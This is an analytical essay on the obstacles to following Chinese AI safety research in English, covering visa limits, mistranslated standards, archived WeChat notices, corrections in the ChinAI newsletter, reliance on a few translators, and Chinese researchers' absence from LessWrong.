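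Foreign governments restrict contact as well. China had the most registered participants at IJCAI, with 669, but the 雷峰网 reporter saw far fewer Chinese attendees. An Bo, next year's programme chair, told the reporter that the German consulate in Guangzhou had refused many visas. In the United States, Ren Mengye of New York University said that he had seen very few collaborations with China, if any, and that colleagues worried about even giving a talk at a Chinese university. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications and found that joint American and Chinese work on AI peaked in 2019. The decline makes it harder for foreign readers to learn what a paper left out, because asking a co-author used to be one of the easiest ways to find out.

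### Posts, textbooks and standards

Researchers write things on social media that they would never put in a paper. During the NeurIPS dispute, Wu Lijun, a Chinese member of the organising committee, wrote on the app Xiaohongshu that researchers could not always tie their fate to other people's rules. The students who answered Han's appeal were blunter. Authors also use Zhihu and WeChat to explain their papers in plainer language, but foreign search engines index WeChat poorly, and the author or the platform can delete a post at any time. It is also hard to tell from a lively argument how many people share either view.

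Textbooks are less useful for following research because they mostly teach established results. They are more useful for finding out what Chinese students learn about robustness and which Chinese terms they use for it.

Official standards are easier to find, but Wagner, Siddiqui, Godek and colleagues warn in their widely used reading list, *China x AI Reference list* (2025), that official English versions sometimes differ from the Chinese in meaningful ways. They also note that the English translation of China's main standard on generative AI, by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, follows an early draft rather than the final text. An accurate quotation from that translation could therefore misstate the final standard.

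### One announcement, from WeChat to English

In 2026 CAICT invited Chinese companies to register for a new round of safety tests. The WeChat announcement was for companies that might take part, so it gave the schedule and the names of the tests but few other details. Foreign readers probably needed background on CAICT and an explanation of what each test measured.

A careful analyst would then save a copy, since CAICT could edit or delete the post. Ding writes that he uses the Internet Archive every week. An archived copy preserves the Chinese wording on a given date, so later readers can check the translation, but it won't include corrections CAICT makes afterwards. Archiving also fails sometimes. The reading list by Wagner and colleagues links to archived copies of several Chinese pages, but marks a 2023 article about CAICT's model testing "failed to archive".

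ChinAI then covered the announcement in English, after its readers had picked the topic from the previous week's issue. Ding mentioned one test from each of five categories and left out the rest. He added that the tests had begun in April 2024 and that CAICT worked with an industry alliance to recruit companies. Because the announcement was so short, he translated a CAICT report from November 2025 instead. The issue's title therefore refers to the 2026 tests while its text reports results from 2025, and a hurried reader could easily confuse the two.

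Another difficulty is ambiguous wording, as in the item "intelligent agent safety/security automation tests" on Ding's list. It appears under "AI-empowered safety/security capabilities", which suggests that CAICT may be testing how well agents do security work, but read alone it sounds like a test of whether agents are safe. Because "safety/security" fits both readings, a reader needs CAICT's description of the test to know which is meant.

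Errors can last longer once other people cite the English version. The reading list recommends issue 315 of ChinAI, in which Ding mistakenly concluded that CAICT had narrowed its tests. He blamed himself, but he may have written too early, since the issue was out by June 2025, when the list was dated, and CAICT released its coding results in July. The correction is in issue 351, and a reader of issue 315 has no particular reason to look there.

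### Depending on a few translators

A small number of people produce much of what English speakers read about Chinese AI safety, and they often work together. Saad Siddiqui helped compile the reading list, led the comparison of Chinese and American documents that Ding co-wrote, and has written for ChinAI. Ding commented on a draft of the list, as did Oliver Guest, who co-wrote the article on China's AI safety association. Such overlap is normal in a small field and brings expertise to each project, but it also means that a mistake or a shared assumption can pass through several publications that look independent.

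Newer publications help only if they draw on the original Chinese sources. The Safe AI Forum, an American non-profit that promotes international cooperation on extreme AI risks, now publishes a fortnightly newsletter. In *Welcome to the China AI Bulletin*, it promises to monitor government filings, standards, company releases and technical safety papers directly. That would give readers a second selection of Chinese papers to compare with Concordia's. However, both organisations want more international cooperation on AI safety, so they may favour similar material.

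Analysts have several ways to limit these problems. Ding publishes his corrections and says how much of a document he has read (about half, for the 2025 CAICT report). Siddiqui and colleagues worked from sources in the original languages. Wagner and colleagues advise people who can't read Chinese not to form strong views from a few sources, and warn that machine translation misses the political significance of particular words.

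Their own list shows why it is worth opening the original. They write that the National Natural Science Foundation disclosed no funding amount for its 2023 call for explainable AI projects, but the Chinese call gives the number and size of the grants. A reader can check this in a few minutes with a machine translator, which handles numbers better than political vocabulary.

### Who is missing from English-language forums

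LessWrong is an English-language forum where many alignment researchers try out ideas before, or instead of, writing papers. The Tsinghua group's attack on Google's Bard and Li and Zhang's study of interactions both date from 2023, but the Chinese safety community had so little presence on LessWrong that year that anyone judging by the forum would probably have concluded that the community barely existed.

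Ideas about deception and loss of control often circulate on forums such as LessWrong long before they reach a conference, so Chinese researchers who don't take part have less influence on them and may hear of them late. But their absence is only weak evidence of what they believe, because posting there means arguing informally in a second language, for no credit from a promotion committee that counts graded papers. A LessWrong reader would also have missed Zhang Bo's and Huang Tiejun's warnings, most of which were in Chinese.

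Chinese researchers also have trouble checking American companies' work, even though many of them read English well. Nobody outside Anthropic and OpenAI can repeat their autoencoder work, because the companies haven't released the weights of the models they studied. Alibaba's Qwen-Scope is easier to check. When the Tsinghua group compared STAIR with OpenAI's deliberative alignment, it could only approximate OpenAI's method. SemiAnalysis's count of published safety results covers only Chinese developers, so it can't show whether Chinese or American companies leave more of their safety work unpublished.
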